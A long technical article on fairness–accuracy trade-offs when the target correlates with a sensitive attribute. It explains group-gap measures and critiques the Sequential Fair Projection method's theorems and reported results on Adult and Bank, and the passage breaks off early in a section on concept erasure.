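# Fairness and accuracy when the prediction target is correlated with a sensitive attribute

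## The prediction setting and the measures of group gaps

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning and statistics concerned with how automated predictions treat different groups of people. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to decide whom to examine further, and courts to decide who waits for trial in jail. When the outcome, such as repayment of a loan, is more common in one group than in another, some of the information that predicts the outcome also reveals the group. A predictor that must treat the groups alike cannot use all of that information, so it is usually less accurate. Researchers call this the fairness–accuracy trade-off.

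The setting has three random variables. X stands for the features, the facts recorded about a person. Y is the target, the outcome to predict. A is the sensitive attribute, which defines the groups whose predictions are compared. A predictor f turns X into a score f(X). For a yes-or-no target, a threshold turns the score into a decision Ŷ, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

The usual test case is a dataset named Adult. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one respondent to the 1994 US Current Population Survey, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. X includes age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and A is sex (1 for men, 0 for women). In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that relied on Adult and built a replacement, ACSIncome, from 1.66 million records of a 2018 census survey.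 Papers from 2026 still report results on Adult.

In Adult, 31.25% of men and 11.36% of women earn above the line, according to Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. These shares are the groups' base rates, π₁ and π₀, and the base-rate gap |π₁ − π₀| is 19.9 percentage points. For a yes-or-no target this gap is all that correlation with A can mean. If p is the share of men, then

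Cov(Y, A) = p(1 − p)(π₁ − π₀),

which is zero only when the base rates are equal. For a numerical target, such as income in dollars, the same formula holds with the group means μ₁ and μ₀ in place of the base rates. But there a zero correlation guarantees less, since two groups can have the same mean income and very different spreads.

The base-rate gap also depends on the income threshold that defines a high earner. Ding and colleagues point out that in 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income overall and the 89th among women. A related census dataset has far fewer high earners, with 10.0% of men and 2.5% of women, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). The gap there is only 7.5 percentage points, but men are four times as likely as women to be high earners, compared with less than three times in Adult.

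### Why deleting the attribute fails

Dropping the column A and training on the rest is an obvious but flawed remedy. The flaw appears even in a simple example with one feature and invented counts for 100 men and 100 women.

| Group | Works over 40 hours a week | People | Earn over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | yes | 60 | 36 |
| Men | no | 40 | 4 |
| Women | yes | 20 | 12 |
| Women | no | 80 | 8 |

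Among both men and women, 60% of those who work long hours earn over $50,000, compared with 10% of those who don't. Removing sex from the inputs therefore does not reduce accuracy once hours are known. The most accurate rule predicts "yes" for long hours and "no" otherwise. Although this rule does not use sex, it selects 60% of the men and 20% of the women. This 40-point gap is twice the 20-point gap in base rates.

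In real data, many features can jointly act as a proxy for the sensitive attribute, as hours do here. Ceccon and colleagues trained a classifier to predict sex from Adult's other columns. Its AUC was 0.935, meaning that it ranks a randomly drawn man and a randomly drawn woman in the right order 93.5% of the time. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained an income model without A on a version of Adult from which they had removed half of the high earners in the lower-rate group. Sex could be predicted from the model's internal features with an AUC of 0.93, and the model's selection rates for men and women differed by 40 percentage points.

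### Gaps in decisions and in errors

Write P₁ and P₀ for probabilities within each group. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of A, and the demographic parity gap measures the departure from it:

Δ_DP = |P₁(Ŷ = 1) − P₀(Ŷ = 1)|.

This formula does not include the true outcome Y, so it appeals to people who distrust the recorded outcomes, or who think the link between A and Y is unjust even where the records are right. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) describes both motives. An unconstrained model often nearly reproduces the base-rate gap. On Adult, *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) reports a parity gap of 19.4 points against a base-rate gap of 19.8. The model can also widen the gap. On a set of face photographs that people had labelled "attractive" or not, the base rates of men and women differed by 40.0 points and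 the model's selection rates by 52.8.

Other measures compare people who share the same true outcome. The true positive rate in group a, TPRₐ = Pₐ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of actual high earners whom the model selects. Equal opportunity requires TPR₁ = TPR₀, and its gap is |TPR₁ − TPR₀|. The false positive rate, FPRₐ = Pₐ(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of everyone else whom the model wrongly selects. Equalized odds requires both rates to be equal across groups. Le Quy and colleagues combine the two gaps by adding them, which gives a scale from 0 to 2. Other researchers take the larger gap, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

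Accuracy parity requires only that the model be right equally often in each group, P₁(Ŷ = Y) = P₀(Ŷ = Y). Ding and colleagues report that a plain logistic regression on Adult is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women. The higher figure for women is not evidence that the model favours them, because so few of them earn more than $50,000 that predicting "no" for every woman would be right 88.6% of the time.

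For the invented counts, the measures come out as follows, with the rule "always no" alongside for comparison.

| Measure | Hours rule, men | Hours rule, women | Gap | Always "no", men | Always "no", women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 20% | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
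| Accuracy | 72% | 84% | 12 | 60% | 80% | 20 |

Calibration concerns the score itself. A score is calibrated if, among people in group a with score s, a share s has the outcome: Pₐ(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s, for every s and both groups. Scores of 0.6 for long hours and 0.1 for the rest meet this exactly, but the decisions based on them fail every other criterion in the table. This pattern is typical because, when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot in general be calibrated and also have equal error rates. Mitchell and colleagues note that good data and a flexible model tend to produce calibration without special effort. This holds even when A is not an input, if the features predict A well. Parikh and colleagues summarize miscalibration by subtracting each group's average score from its base rate and taking the absolute difference between the two results, which is zero for the hours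 scores.

For numerical predictions the counterpart of accuracy parity is the gap in mean squared error,

|E[(Y − f(X))² | A = 1] − E[(Y − f(X))² | A = 0]|.

Mean squared error also applies to scores for a yes-or-no target. The scores based on hours have a mean squared error of 0.18 for men and 0.12 for women, a gap of 0.06. More men than women are in the long-hours category, where the outcome is harder to predict.

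With more than two groups, researchers usually report the difference between the most and least favoured groups, so very small groups can dominate the result. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset on the re-arrest of criminal defendants. One model had an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the worst possible value. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people, which together held only 8 of the 1,235 test records, reduced the gap to 0.296.

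### Gaps between whole distributions

The parity gap can be small at one threshold and large at another. Suppose half the women have a score of 0.4 and half 0.6, while half the men have 0.2 and half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 selects half of each, but a threshold of 0.7 selects half the men and no women.

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, distinguish weak parity, where the groups have equal mean predictions, from strong parity, where the groups' entire prediction distributions are the same. The scores just described satisfy only weak parity. Measuring how far they are from strong parity requires a distance between distributions.

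The Wasserstein distance is the most common choice. For scores on a line one can picture it by lining up each group from lowest to highest and pairing people of equal rank. With Qₐ(u) for the score at rank u in group a (u runs from 0 to 1), the two usual versions are

W₁ = ∫ |Q₁(u) − Q₀(u)| du and W₂² = ∫ (Q₁(u) − Q₀(u))² du.

In the example, every pair is 0.2 apart, so W₁ and W₂ are both 0.2. For scores between 0 and 1, W₁ equals the demographic parity gap averaged over all thresholds.

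Tierny and colleagues define the unfairness of a predictor as the smallest weighted average of squared W₂ distances from the groups' distributions to one common distribution. For linear models with normally distributed features they show that it splits in two:

U(f) = Var(E[f | A]) + Var(SD(f | A)).

The first part comes from differences in the groups' means, and the second from differences in their spreads. The split also applies to the small example because its two distributions have the same shape. Their means are equal, so all the unfairness comes from the difference between their standard deviations, 0.3 and 0.1. The variance of these two values is 0.01, which is the total unfairness.

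Distance covariance is a measure of dependence that is zero exactly when f and A are independent. Let f₁ and f₁′ be two independent draws from the men's scores, and f₀ and f₀′ two from the women's. Then

dCov²(f, A) = 2p²(1 − p)² (2E|f₁ − f₀| − E|f₁ − f₁′| − E|f₀ − f₀′|).

The bracket compares how far apart scores are across groups with how far apart they are within groups. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter formula that is exact only for groups of equal size. In the example, the bracket is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and with equal groups dCov² is 0.025. If men made up a tenth of the population, the same scores would give about 0.003. A low dCov² can therefore mean that the groups have similar scores or only that one group is small, so W₁ is easier to interpret.

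A published method can have a small parity gap at one threshold and a much larger one at another. FairSplit, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, separates a neural network's internal features into a part for prediction and a part that absorbs group information. On Adult, it reduced the parity gap in decisions to 1.0 point. The gap averaged 2.4 points across thresholds but reached 19.8 at the worst one. Most scores fell in a narrow band below 0.5, where a small change in the threshold changes many decisions. Someone who used the model at another threshold could find most of the original disparity still there.

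### Splitting the variance of the target

For squared error there is an exact account of how much of Y goes with group membership. The law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | A]) + E[Var(Y | A)].

The first term is the variance between groups, and the second is the average variance within them. Suppose two groups of equal size have mean incomes of $60,000 and $40,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000 in each. In thousands of dollars, each group mean is 10 away from the overall mean of 50, so the between-group variance is 10² = 100. The within-group variance is 20² = 400. The total variance is 500, and group membership accounts for a fifth of it.

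With two groups, the between-group part of the variance is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)², or p(1 − p)(π₁ − π₀)² for a yes-or-no target. For Adult, where about 68% of the records are men, this comes to 0.0086 out of a total variance of 0.187. Sex therefore accounts for under 5% of the variance in who earns more than $50,000, even though the base rates differ by 20 percentage points. Whether a group difference is called large or small can depend on which of these two figures is used.

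The law also holds if we replace A with the features X, or with a representation R, which is a transformed version of X used to train the predictor. The best prediction from R under squared error is E[Y | R]. Its variance, Var(E[Y | R]), is the explained variance, and the rest of Var(Y), E[Var(Y | R)], is the lowest mean squared error that any predictor based on R can reach. In the hours example, Var(Y) is 0.21, of which hours explain 0.06, leaving an error of 0.15.

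### The trade-off curve and the constant predictor

Every predictor has an error and a gap, and so corresponds to a point on a plane. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines the trade-off of a family of classifiers as the set of such points, with accuracy on one axis and the parity gap on the other. The best of them form the Pareto frontier, or trade-off curve: the lowest error achievable at each permitted gap δ,

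e*(δ) = min { error(f) : gap(f) ≤ δ }.

The curve can never rise as δ grows, because a looser limit still admits every predictor that met the tighter one.

With the invented counts, a rule that predicts "yes" for a random fraction t of the people with long hours and "no" for everyone else has a parity gap of 40t points and an error of 30 − 8t percent. No rule based on hours alone has a lower error at the same gap, so the curve is a straight line from 22% error at a gap of 40 points to 30% error at a gap of zero, where the rule always predicts "no".

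A constant prediction is possible for any dataset, and it satisfies demographic parity exactly because it is the same for everybody and therefore independent of A. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) also makes this observation. A constant prediction satisfies equalized odds as well, so a method with a small gap is useful only if it predicts better than a constant. Whether it can do so at exact parity depends on which inputs it may use. In the example, a rule that uses A can select the 20 women with long hours and 20 of the 60 men with long hours, which gives equal selection rates at 26% error, compared with 30% for a constant prediction.

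Le Quy and colleagues report one high earner for every 3.03 other people in the Adult dataset, so always predicting "no" is right 75.2% of the time (the figure shifts a little with the treatment of incomplete rows). Shi and colleagues compared their own method with seven other fairness methods on this dataset. An unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 84.90% and a parity gap of 17.37 points. Their method had an accuracy of 76.88%, less than two points above always predicting "no", and a gap of 3.78 points. Six of the seven other methods had accuracies below 75.2% and gaps of 3.9 to 7.6 points, so always predicting "no", which has no gap, does better than all six on both measures.

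Part of the problem is that a constant prediction has high accuracy when one outcome is rare. Shkabrii and colleagues instead use average precision, which is higher when a model ranks the actual high earners first. A constant score doesn't rank anyone, so its average precision is only the base rate, about 25% on Adult, compared with 76.7% for their unconstrained model and 72.9% for FairSplit. The choice of task matters too. On ACSIncome, the best constant is 63.1% accurate and the strongest model that Ding and colleagues trained is 79.7% accurate, which leaves nearly 17 points in which methods can differ. On a companion task, predicting whether someone still lives at last year's address, the figures are 73.6% and 75.7%. A method that enforces parity there and loses two points of accuracy has lost nearly all of the model's advantage over the constant.

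## Feature directions that carry both target and group information

In the working-hours example, one feature held all the information about both income and sex, so a method could only keep it or drop it. Most datasets have many features, and the best predictor of Y combines them. A direction in feature space is a weighted sum of the features, bᵀX = b₁X₁ + … + b_dX_d, with fixed weights b. If some directions predict Y and others predict A, a method can delete the directions that predict A and still predict Y from the rest. How much information about Y remains depends on how the two sets of directions lie relative to each other.

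### Two central subspaces

Sufficient dimension reduction is a family of statistical methods that look for a few directions holding all the information in X about an outcome. A matrix B, whose columns are directions, is sufficient for Y if

Y ⟂ X | BᵀX,

where ⟂ stands for independence. Among people with the same values of BᵀX, the rest of X does not help to predict Y. Many matrices meet this condition (the full set of features always does), so the interesting one is the smallest. *A convex formulation for high-dimensional sparse sliced inverse regression* (2018) gives the usual definition, due to Cook in 1994: the central subspace is the intersection of all subspaces that meet the condition. Under regularity conditions it meets the condition too. Write S_Y for the central subspace of Y and S_A for that of A, with dimensions q and r.

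Suppose that pay is hours worked times an hourly wage that depends only on education. No single weighted sum of hours and education determines pay, so S_Y contains both directions and q = 2. Suppose also that hours and height together hold all the information about sex. Then S_A contains the hours and height directions, so r = 2, and the two subspaces share the hours direction. Linear and logistic regression assume that Y depends on one weighted sum of the features, so q = 1 in those models.

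The oldest estimator, sliced inverse regression, sorts people by Y, cuts the list into slices and averages X within each slice. If the features are unrelated to each other and only hours and education affect pay, the slices will differ in average hours and education but not in average height. *Slicing-free Inverse Regression in High-dimensional Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2023) states that this works when the expected value of X given BᵀX is a linear function of BᵀX. Normal distributions and others with elliptical contours satisfy this condition. Adult is not guaranteed to satisfy it, because many of its columns, such as occupation, are categories.

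*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) explains that the two outcomes of a binary variable already form the slices. Sliced inverse regression compares the average of X between slices, so it finds at most one direction for a binary A. Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) also compares the spread of X within slices and can find more. Shi and colleagues use a variant of SAVE.

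### Keeping some of the shared directions

The first methods of this type deleted everything in S_A. *Learning Fair Representations for Kernel Models* (2019) took this approach and warned that the remaining subspace may have too few dimensions to predict Y accurately. Shi and colleagues let the user restore part of what is deleted.

Let φ₁, …, φ_s be perpendicular directions of unit length that span the shared subspace S_Y ∩ S_A. Let Q be the matrix that removes from X its component in S_A, so that QX is what remains after the deletion. Applying sufficient dimension reduction to Y and QX gives a matrix B̃ of directions that predict Y without S_A. The representation that keeps m shared directions is then

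R⁽ᵐ⁾ = (B̃ᵀX, φ₁ᵀX, …, φₘᵀX), for m = 0, 1, …, s.

In the pay example, with unrelated features, R⁽⁰⁾ contains only education, and R⁽¹⁾ contains education and hours. Neither contains height, because height predicts sex but not pay. The predictor for each m is the best one under squared error, f⁽ᵐ⁾ = E[Y | R⁽ᵐ⁾].

The number of possible steps is often very small. If Y follows a linear or logistic regression, S_Y is a line, so s = 1 if S_A contains that line and s = 0 otherwise. The sequence from m = 0 to m = s then has no intermediate stage.

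### The error and the group gap

With f*(X) = E[Y | X] for the best prediction from all features and σ² for the noise that no feature explains, Shi and colleagues prove that

E[(Y − f⁽ᵐ⁾)²] = Δ(m) + σ², where Δ(m) = E[Var(f*(X) | R⁽ᵐ⁾)].

Δ(m) is the explained variance lost by using R⁽ᵐ⁾ instead of X, and it equals Var(f*(X)) − Var(f⁽ᵐ⁾). This holds because the prediction f⁽ᵐ⁾ is the average of f*(X) among people with the same R⁽ᵐ⁾, so its error comes from the spread of f*(X) around that average and from the noise. These are uncorrelated because the noise averages zero for every value of X.

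The theorem also includes the inequality Δ(m + 1) ≤ Δ(m). This holds because each representation contains the one before it, and extra information cannot make the best prediction worse. The argument is sound and applies to any growing list of features, whether or not they relate to central subspaces. It does not determine how large Δ(0) is or show that Δ(s) = 0. The paper asserts that Δ(s) = 0 because R⁽ˢ⁾ recovers all of S_Y.

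For the group gap the paper uses distance covariance. With f₁ and f₀ for draws of the prediction from the two groups, and f and f′ for two independent draws from the whole population, the theorem states

dCov²(f⁽ᵐ⁾, A) = 2p(1 − p)(E|f₁ − f₀| − E|f − f′|).

This shorter formula is exact only for groups of equal size. The proof multiplies the average difference between two people's predictions by the average difference between two people's group labels, as if the two differences were independent. In general they are not, because the two pairs share a person. With unequal groups, the formula can even give a negative value for a quantity that is a square. Suppose men make up 90% of the population and have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, while every woman has a score of 0.5. The shorter formula gives −0.009, but the correct value is 0.002.

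The bracketed term in the correct formula given earlier is the energy distance, a standard statistic for comparing two samples. *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing* (Panda, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proved that comparing groups by energy distance is equivalent to using distance correlation, the rescaled form of distance covariance, to test whether the data depend on the group label. The choice of measure is therefore reasonable, and only the stated formula needs correcting.

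Even the repaired formula does not imply that the gap grows with m, and in some cases the gap shrinks. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal features. Let A be 1 when X₁ is positive and X₂ is negative, and let the best prediction of Y be X₁ + X₂³/2. Both features carry information about both Y and A, so s = 2. If the representation keeps only one of them, the groups' mean predictions differ by 1.06. Adding the other lowers the error and makes the means equal, because the two features' contributions to the gap cancel exactly.

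### Two directions at 45 degrees

The theorem about which directions survive the deletion has a more serious problem. With B for a basis of S_Y, it states

span(B̃) ⊆ span(QB) = S_Y ∩ S_A^⊥,

where S_A^⊥ contains the directions perpendicular to S_A. In words, deleting S_A leaves exactly those directions of S_Y that were perpendicular to S_A all along.

Two features are enough to test this. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal, let A be 1 when X₁ > 0, and let

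Y = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 + noise.

S_A is the line along X₁, and S_Y is the diagonal, 45 degrees from X₁. The two lines meet only at zero, so s = 0. Deleting X₁ leaves X₂, so span(QB) is the line along X₂. But S_Y ∩ S_A^⊥ contains only the zero vector, because the diagonal is not perpendicular to X₁. The identity span(QB) = S_Y ∩ S_A^⊥ therefore fails.

The best prediction from both features is (X₁ + X₂)/√2, with variance 1. The best prediction from X₂ alone is X₂/√2, with variance ½. Deleting the A direction therefore removes half the explained variance, even though the subspaces share no direction. Since s = 0, Δ(s) is also ½ rather than zero. Shi and colleagues say that fairness causes no loss of accuracy when S_Y is perpendicular to S_A, but they decompose S_Y as if it always consisted of a part inside S_A and a part perpendicular to it, with nothing at an angle in between.

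If the angle between the two directions is θ, the best prediction is X₁ cos θ + X₂ sin θ, and deleting X₁ removes a fraction cos² θ of the prediction's variance.

| Angle between the Y direction and the A direction | Shared directions, s | Explained variance lost by deleting the A direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0% |
| 60° | 0 | 25% |
| 45° | 0 | 50% |
| 30° | 0 | 75% |
| 10° | 0 | 97% |
| 0° | 1 | 100% |

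The loss depends on the angle between the target and group directions. As that angle shrinks, the count s stays at zero until the directions coincide, even though nearly all the explained variance is lost before then. In higher dimensions, if the features are uncorrelated and normally distributed with unit variance, and Y is linear in them, the share lost is cos² of the angle between the Y direction and the subspace S_A. Curved relationships lose more. If Y depends on the square of the diagonal direction, deleting X₁ removes 75% of the explained variance, compared with 50% when Y is linear in that direction.

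*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) deals with this kind of overlap in models that process images and text. It notes that a sensitive attribute and other content can be "partially entangled", so deleting directions also removes useful information. Its method lets users adjust the number of deleted directions.

The angle depends on the features' units, so the formula requires features on a common scale. Doubling the values of X₂ changes the angle from 45 to 27 degrees without changing what anyone can predict. The angle also doesn't measure how strongly A depends on its direction. Suppose X₁ only slightly changes the odds of A, with P(A = 1 | X₁) = Φ(0.1X₁), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The groups' mean predictions then differ by 0.11, compared with 1.13 when X₁ determines A. Deleting X₁ would remove this smaller gap but still lose half the explained variance, though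 a nonlinear representation can lose less.

### When the kept features still reveal the group

The paper states that the representation is independent of A at m = 0. This is true for standard normal features, because the deleted and kept parts of X are independent and A depends only on the deleted part. It may not be true when the features are correlated.

If we add a third feature X₃ to the example, with correlation 0.8 to X₁ and 0 to X₂, and all three are jointly normal, A still depends on X₁ alone. S_A is therefore still the line along X₁, and the method deletes only X₁. The sign of X₃ then predicts A correctly 79.5% of the time. X₃ also helps to predict Y because it is correlated with the deleted X₁, so the best prediction after the deletion is (X₂ + 0.8X₃)/√2. The group means of this prediction differ by 0.72, 64% of the original difference. The first half of the theorem, span(B̃) ⊆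 span(QB), also fails, since X₃ belongs in B̃ and span(QB) contains only X₂.

One repair is to subtract from each kept feature the part that the deleted directions predict, which here means subtracting 0.8X₁ from X₃. This makes the kept features independent of the deleted directions if the features are jointly normal, but otherwise it removes only the linear dependence. Putting every column on the same scale, as Shi and colleagues do with their real datasets, does not help because it leaves the correlations between columns unchanged.

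### Finding shared directions from data

To estimate the shared directions, the method first computes a matrix M_Y whose columns span S_Y, and a matrix M_A for S_A, with SAVE or a similar technique. With Σ for the covariance matrix of X, it then solves the generalized eigenvalue problem

M_Y Σ M_A ν = λ Σ ν.

The solutions are pairs of a direction ν and a number λ. By the theorem, the s leading directions span the shared subspace. A large λ means that a direction matters for both Y and A, and the method adds directions in order of λ.

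In the 45-degree example, Σ is the identity matrix. If b is the diagonal direction, e₁ is the direction of X₁, and θ is the angle between them, then, up to scale, M_Y = bbᵀ and M_A = e₁e₁ᵀ. Their product is cos θ · be₁ᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is b, with eigenvalue cos² θ = ½. So the algorithm finds one shared direction where the definition gives none. The proof assumes that the rescaled product matrix is symmetric, but in this example that holds only at 0 and 90 degrees, not at the angles in between.

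The mistake is partly fortunate. In practice the algorithm counts every pair of directions that are not perpendicular, and its eigenvalue contains the squared cosine that determines the loss. At m = 1 it would restore b and recover the lost half of the explained variance, but it would go directly from a predictor independent of A to the unconstrained one. A user who wants a predictor between the two needs to keep a fraction of a direction, which the method does not allow.

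The full procedure, Sequential Fair Projection, runs as follows.

1. Estimate M_Y, M_A and Σ, and form the product matrix M_YΣM_A.
2. Estimate its rank ŝ with the ladle estimator, which looks for the point where the eigenvalues become small and the eigenvectors start to vary between resampled datasets. The experiments use 30 resamples.
3. Solve the eigenvalue problem for the ŝ shared directions.
4. Delete S_A from X, and apply dimension reduction again to find the remaining directions that predict Y.
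5. Train one model for each m from 0 to ŝ, and record its accuracy and parity gap on validation data.
6. Among the models with more than 95% of the accuracy of a model trained on all features, choose the one with the smallest gap.

Users can change the 95% to another share and substitute other measures of accuracy and fairness. The paper's experiments used the largest gap at any threshold, instead of the parity gap, to choose m.

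Further theorems show that, despite sampling error, the weights of a model trained on R⁽ᵐ⁾ approach their ideal values at the usual rate of 1/√n, with additional variance because the directions are themselves estimates. This variance includes terms divided by the differences between eigenvalues. When two shared directions have nearly equal eigenvalues, a small change in the data can swap or mix them, so "the first shared direction" has no stable meaning. The theorems also bound the distance between these weights and those of an unconstrained model. More data reduces the part of this distance due to sampling but not the part due to the deleted directions.

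### The simulations

Shi and colleagues tested the procedure on synthetic data, using n = 5000 samples (4000 for training) and 30 repetitions. They drew 10 standard normal features and gave Y and A eight directions each, with s = 6 in common. Y consisted of five numerical targets, each a random weighted sum plus noise. A was 1 when a noisy score passed a threshold, which happened for about one sample in six. Finally, they changed the features of every sample with A = 1 by adding half the exponential of the features' component along A's directions.

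As m increased, the prediction error of a linear regression fell, and its weights approached those of a regression on all features. The differences between the groups in error and in feature distribution both grew. This is the expected pattern, but two details of the design affect what can be concluded from it.

The overlap between S_Y and S_A differs from what the settings suggest. Five targets that are weighted sums of the features can depend on at most five directions, so S_Y has dimension five, not eight. With random weights, only three of those directions lie inside S_A before the alteration, and the other two are at an angle to it. Averaged over the random draws, the features explain 16 units of variance in each target, and deleting S_A removes 12 of them, which is more than the three-fifths that the count of shared directions would suggest.

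The team altered the features of people with A = 1 after generating Y. A linear model therefore predicts these people's outcomes badly, because it sees distorted versions of the features that produced them. The model takes in more of the distortion as it uses more directions, so a growing difference in error between the groups follows almost directly from the design.

Another simulation violated the assumption that a few directions suffice. It used 30 features and added the average squared feature, ‖X‖²/30, to both Y and the score used to generate A. This term involves every direction, so S_Y and S_A both fill the whole space and s = 30. The method estimated s as 28, and the trends were the same as before. With all features, the root mean squared error was 3.18 and the difference between the groups was 3.06.

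The added curvature was slight, however. For standard normal features, the extra term has a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with nearly 8 for the linear part of each target. If the noise was the same as in the first simulation, noise and curvature together would produce an error of only 0.56, so most of the 3.18 error must come from the altered features. The simulation therefore tests how the method handles many directions more than how it handles strongly curved relationships. Shi and colleagues name such relationships as a limitation and suggest mapping the features into a larger space first. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) does not rely on linear directions, because they may not capture complex data such as images and text.

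### Adult and Bank

The experiments on real data used the Adult and Bank datasets. Bank comes from the marketing campaigns of a Portuguese bank. The task is to predict whether a client will open a deposit, and the groups are clients over and under 25. The results are averages over 20 runs, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Measure | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, Sequential Fair Projection | Bank, logistic regression | Bank, Sequential Fair Projection |
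|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.90 | 76.88 | 91.17 | 89.66 |
| Demographic parity gap | 17.37 | 3.78 | 6.72 | 0.51 |
| True positive rate gap | 6.87 | 4.43 | 2.62 | 2.33 |
| Largest gap at any threshold | 35.12 | 10.52 | 26.28 | 10.57 |

On Adult, Sequential Fair Projection cut the parity gap by more than three quarters but lowered accuracy by eight points. It kept between 9% and 17% of logistic regression's accuracy advantage over always predicting "no", depending on which baseline figure applies. Always predicting "no" is 75.2% accurate without the incomplete rows and 76.07% accurate with them, according to Grinnell College's *uci census codebook*.

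Using an ordinary logistic regression's decision for a random 22% of people and predicting "no" for everyone else shrinks the parity gap proportionally, from 17.37 to 3.78 points, with accuracy between 77.3% and 78.0%. This is slightly more accurate than the fair representation at the same gap.

The result also conflicts with the 95% rule on Adult, where accuracy must exceed 80.66%. The reported model falls almost four points short, and the standard deviation of its accuracy between runs is under half a point. The rule applies to validation accuracy and the table reports test accuracy, but the two are unlikely to differ that much by chance. On Bank, the reported model passes the 86.61% threshold.

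The Bank result is also better in other ways. About 88% of the bank's clients did not open a deposit, so the constant prediction is about 88% accurate. Sequential Fair Projection keeps roughly half of the accuracy advantage over that baseline while nearly eliminating the parity gap. The lottery would reach only about 88.5% accuracy at the same gap. However, on both datasets the groups' selection rates still differ by more than 10 points at the worst threshold, so the predictions are far from independent of A.

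In the paper's table, Sequential Fair Projection has the highest accuracy of the fairness methods on both datasets. Four of the seven methods it is compared with (AdvDebias, FairMixup, DRAlign and DiffMCDP) change how a neural network is trained. According to the paper's appendix, the team ran these four with code that Jin, Li and Feng published in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (2024). Jin and colleagues measured average precision, not accuracy, but their figures are almost the same as the accuracy figures in the table.

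| Method | Adult, "accuracy" in Shi and colleagues | Adult, average precision in Jin and colleagues | Bank, "accuracy" in Shi and colleagues | Bank, average precision in Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDebias | 76.49 | 76.52 | 60.56 | 60.54 |
| FairMixup | 74.48 | 74.52 | 59.48 | 59.45 |
| DRAlign | 75.01 | 74.98 | 59.12 | 58.19 |
| DiffMCDP | 73.93 | 73.90 | 60.01 | 59.98 |

So these four rows very probably contain average precision under the wrong heading. An accuracy of 60% on Bank would be hard to explain anyway, since always predicting the majority class gives 88%. The earlier comparison on Adult, where six methods appeared to do worse than always predicting "no", is therefore not valid for three of those methods, FairMixup, DRAlign and DiffMCDP.

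The four methods look much better when measured on their own scale. The unconstrained network of Jin and colleagues has an average precision of 76.77% on Adult. FairMixup lowers this by 2.25 points and reduces the parity gap from 19.67 to 3.87 points, about the same gap that Sequential Fair Projection reaches. Jin and colleagues also applied a 95% rule, to average precision, and all their Adult results are consistent with it. Their parity gap compares the shares of positive predictions, while Shi and colleagues define it by average scores in their appendix, so even the gap columns may mix two measures.

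The other three competitors, INLP, RLACE and SUP, erase group information from a representation. Their reported accuracies are 68% to 73% on Adult and 70% to 73% on Bank, lower on both than always predicting the majority outcome. Erasure alone cannot explain this, because a logistic regression trained on useless features learns to predict the majority outcome. The settings in the appendix, such as 100 iterations for INLP, do not explain it either. Until someone reruns all the methods with one measure of accuracy, the table cannot be used to rank Sequential Fair Projection against any of its seven competitors.

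## Deleting group information from a learned representation

A neural network turns a text or an image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, from which a simple classifier can predict Y. The individual numbers have no labels such as "hours" or "education", but many of them together usually reveal the group. Researchers call removing this information concept erasure. Here the features X are the embedding, and R is the embedding after erasure.

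### Training against a network that guesses A

Adversarial training removes the information while the network is learning. An encoder produces R, a predictor f estimates Y from R, and another network h, the adversary, guesses A from R. The adversary minimizes its own loss L_A. The encoder and f minimize

L_Y(f(R), Y) − λ L_A(h(R), A),

so the encoder gains when the adversary fails, and λ sets how much that counts. In practice, a gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder.

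With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best possible adversary has a loss of H(A) − I(R; A). H(A) is the entropy of A, and I(R; A) is the mutual information between R and A, which is zero exactly when they are independent. Against that adversary, the encoder would minimize L_Y + λ I(R; A), up to a constant. A real adversary has limited size and training, so the encoder can succeed by hiding A from that adversary alone. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 result by Elazar and Goldberg that newly trained adversaries can often recover A from the finished representation. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tests five earlier erasure methods, one of them adversarial, on a fine-tuned language model. Even after the best of them, a nonlinear classifier predicted gender or race with accuracy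 12 to 14 points above chance.

### Deleting directions

Other methods leave the trained network alone and edit its embeddings. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict A and deletes the direction of its weight vector w:

X → (I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²)X.

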